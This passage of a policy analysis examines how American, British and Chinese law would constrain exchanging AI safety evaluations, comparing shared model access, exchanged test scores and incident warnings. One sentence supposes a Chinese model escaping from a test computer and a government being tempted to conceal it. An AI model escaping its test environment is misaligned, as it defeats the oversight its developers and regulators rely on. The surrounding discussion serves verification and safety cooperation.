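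Suspicion of American motives adds to the difficulty. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear of losing the race. People who believe that will probably see a request for early access as an attempt to find out how far China has got. The trade truce is also fragile, according to Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), who warned that Washington might answer the draft catalogue with restrictions of its own.

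The same article quotes Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics, a Berlin consultancy, who takes a calmer view and says that in most cases an export control is not an export ban. Chinese experts similarly told Global Times that companies could still export restricted technology if they followed the rules. Catherine Thorbecke, a columnist in The Straits Times, thinks Beijing is showing that it could stop the flow of models but is not actually stopping it. If these views are right, officials want to be asked for permission and will often grant it.

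The draft supports these writers. It exempts APIs and offers automatic licences for open releases, joint research and standards work, which a government would be unlikely to do if it meant to seal off its models. Fudan's centre was very critical of American inspections in March, but after the May summit Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising".

Separating the requests resolves much of this disagreement. Burnham's argument is strong for weights and the logs of state hacking tests, and Xu's for public services, published methods and company scores. Their real conflict is over Request 3, where the evidence for now favours refusal. The developer would gain little from a test, its regulators would be taking a risk, and American officials have used earlier results to tell the world not to buy Chinese models. A clear offer from Washington might change that,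 depending on what Washington is free to offer.

### The American and British side

American law has recently been stricter than the Chinese draft on this point. On 2 June 2026 an executive order asked American companies to submit new models for 30 days of voluntary testing before release. Later that month Anthropic released Fable, a reportedly safer version of its Mythos model, without submitting it for testing. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign staff. It dropped the restrictions after three weeks of talks with the company, according to FDD.

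The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for something the published rules do not clearly cover. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter counted remote access through an API as a "release" of controlled technology. The firm found this hard to reconcile with the department's earlier approach. It also noted that the law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and that the letter did not identify any such item.

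A court might have agreed with these objections, but the restrictions ended before any court ruled, and the department can send another letter at any time. Four months later MOFCOM took the opposite position on API access, in a draft that would let a British official question a restricted Chinese model without an export licence. Under the American letter, a Chinese official who questioned Mythos would have counted as receiving controlled technology.

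American controls on weights are also unsettled. A rule from the end of the Biden administration covered the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration has said it will not enforce the rule. An American company that offered closed weights to a Chinese state laboratory could still expect the Commerce Department to contact it within days.

The US Entity List limits who could take part on the Chinese side, because it includes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. American companies need a licence to send a listed organisation goods, software or technology that falls under US export rules. Those rules do not cover published material, so an American evaluator could point the academy to a public set of test questions but could not send it unpublished testing software without a licence. Washington could issue one, or deal with an institute that is not on the list.

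New American chip rules could also hinder testing. Days before Trump left for Shenzhen, the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centres, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. The Hangzhou developer could avoid Chinese data rules by hosting its model in Singapore and letting CAISI test it there. But if the servers in Singapore ran on rented American chips, the developer might now need an American licence before CAISI could test the model.

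Confidentiality is a separate obstacle. Developers who show a government an unreleased model expect it to keep what it learns confidential. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority. Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to pass on a trade secret without permission in order to benefit a foreign power. CAISI and the UK institute therefore could not trade their files on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for Chinese files unless the companies agreed. Anthropic, which does not serve China, seems unlikely to agree.

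That still leaves Washington with a few things to give:

- the weights of American open models, which Chinese laboratories can already download;
- unclassified test questions and methods;
- scores for closed American models, with the developers' consent;
- warnings about serious incidents.

The results of the hacking benchmark that the June order created are classified, so an American official could not include those without special authority.

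Britain has less to trade, because the best models it tests belong to American companies, but it can offer its expertise. The UK institute already publishes its Inspect testing software for anyone to use, and it could explain to Chinese colleagues how it designs and scores tests. British export law covers electronic transfers of listed technology, and the government can require a licence for unlisted technology that may have a military use in China. A seminar on how to grade answers about biology would be safe under both rules, as long as nobody shared the dangerous answers.

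Neither country qualifies for the easier export terms that MOFCOM has promised to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Roytburg, the organization started in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

### Three possible exchanges

In an even exchange, the two governments could give each other the same access to models. They could instead each test their own models and share the same kinds of results, or only warn each other when something goes wrong.

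| | Identical access | Same categories, own tests | Incident warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each side gives | API access to its best unreleased models | Scores and methods for agreed dangers | Notice of a serious incident |
| Chinese law | Needs a political decision and a named approver | Company scores and published methods pass; state results need consent | Passes if the government sends the notice |
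| American and British law | Needs the developers' consent; Washington could block API access | Passes with the developers' consent, except for classified tests | Passes, except for classified details |
| What the other side can check | Most | Some | Little |
| Result | Fails for now | Survives in a narrow form | Survives |

Identical access sounds fair and would be the most useful for safety, but it fails mainly because each government would have to make an exception to its own policy at the same time. Beijing would have to tell a developer that a test for a rival government was acceptable. Washington would have to let a Chinese institute query models that it withheld from every foreigner in June, and persuade the companies to agree. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that access to American models should not be negotiable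 at all.

An exchange of pre-release access would be less equal than it looked. An American developer would be showing the Chinese side something it could never otherwise see, while a Chinese developer would often be showing a model only a few weeks before its public release. Beijing might reply that the purpose of a pre-release test is to see the model early.

**Incident warnings** are the easiest to reconcile with both legal systems, and the two governments have already agreed to them. The Data Security Law's approval rule would not block them, because the authorities that give approval would be sending the warnings. The vulnerability rules bind the people who find a flaw and do not appear to stop the industry ministry from passing on reports it receives. American officials would only have to remove classified details and, where necessary, company secrets.

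The channel is still mostly an idea. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear which incidents would count as serious. If a Chinese model escaped from a test computer and did no damage, Beijing would have to decide whether to tell a rival about an embarrassing failure that the rival might never discover. Either government would be strongly tempted to keep such a failure secret.

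Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different order to the UN Security Council in September, Roytburg reported. He wanted countries to first make small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and then set up a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the alerts, the step they could take without changing any law, but a warning system provides little information about a model that has not yet caused an incident.

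**Sharing the same categories of results** would be more informative. Each side could test its three strongest models every six months for hacking ability, loss of control and help with biological weapons, then send the other side the nine scores with a short description of each test. Chinese companies could probably supply scores from their own tests. If CAICT ran the tests, the industry ministry would have to agree that the results were not work secrets. The American scores would need the developers' consent and could not come from the classified benchmark.

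Even this modest exchange would need to be put in writing. MacCarthy and Schonander favour an informal exchange of technical good practice on cyber threats, weapons and reliability failures, with no negotiated agreement. They also want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts. Informality would suit the Americans, whose testing bodies already work by consent, but it would be a problem for the Chinese participants, because an engineer who sends scores to Washington needs to be able to show who approved it. After three years each side would have sent 54 scores, and a collection can become a state secret even when no single score is one. A one-page understanding that named the approving office on each side and stated that the series was not secret would protect the engineer far better than good relations would.

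The main weakness is that each side would have to trust the other's tests of its own models. The governments could reduce this problem by also testing some models that both can download. For example, CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory might each ask GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss the same 200 questions. If they ran and graded the tests in the same way, chance alone would rarely put their scores for a model more than 10 percentage points apart. A bigger gap would show that one of them was setting up the model differently or grading more generously, and they could find out why without revealing any secrets. Neither country requires a licence for published weights or public questions, so the two institutes could begin before their governments had agreed on anything else.

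A close match would show that a score of 40 per cent from Shanghai meant roughly the same as one from Washington, which neither government now has much reason to assume. It would not prove that either side was honest about its closed models.
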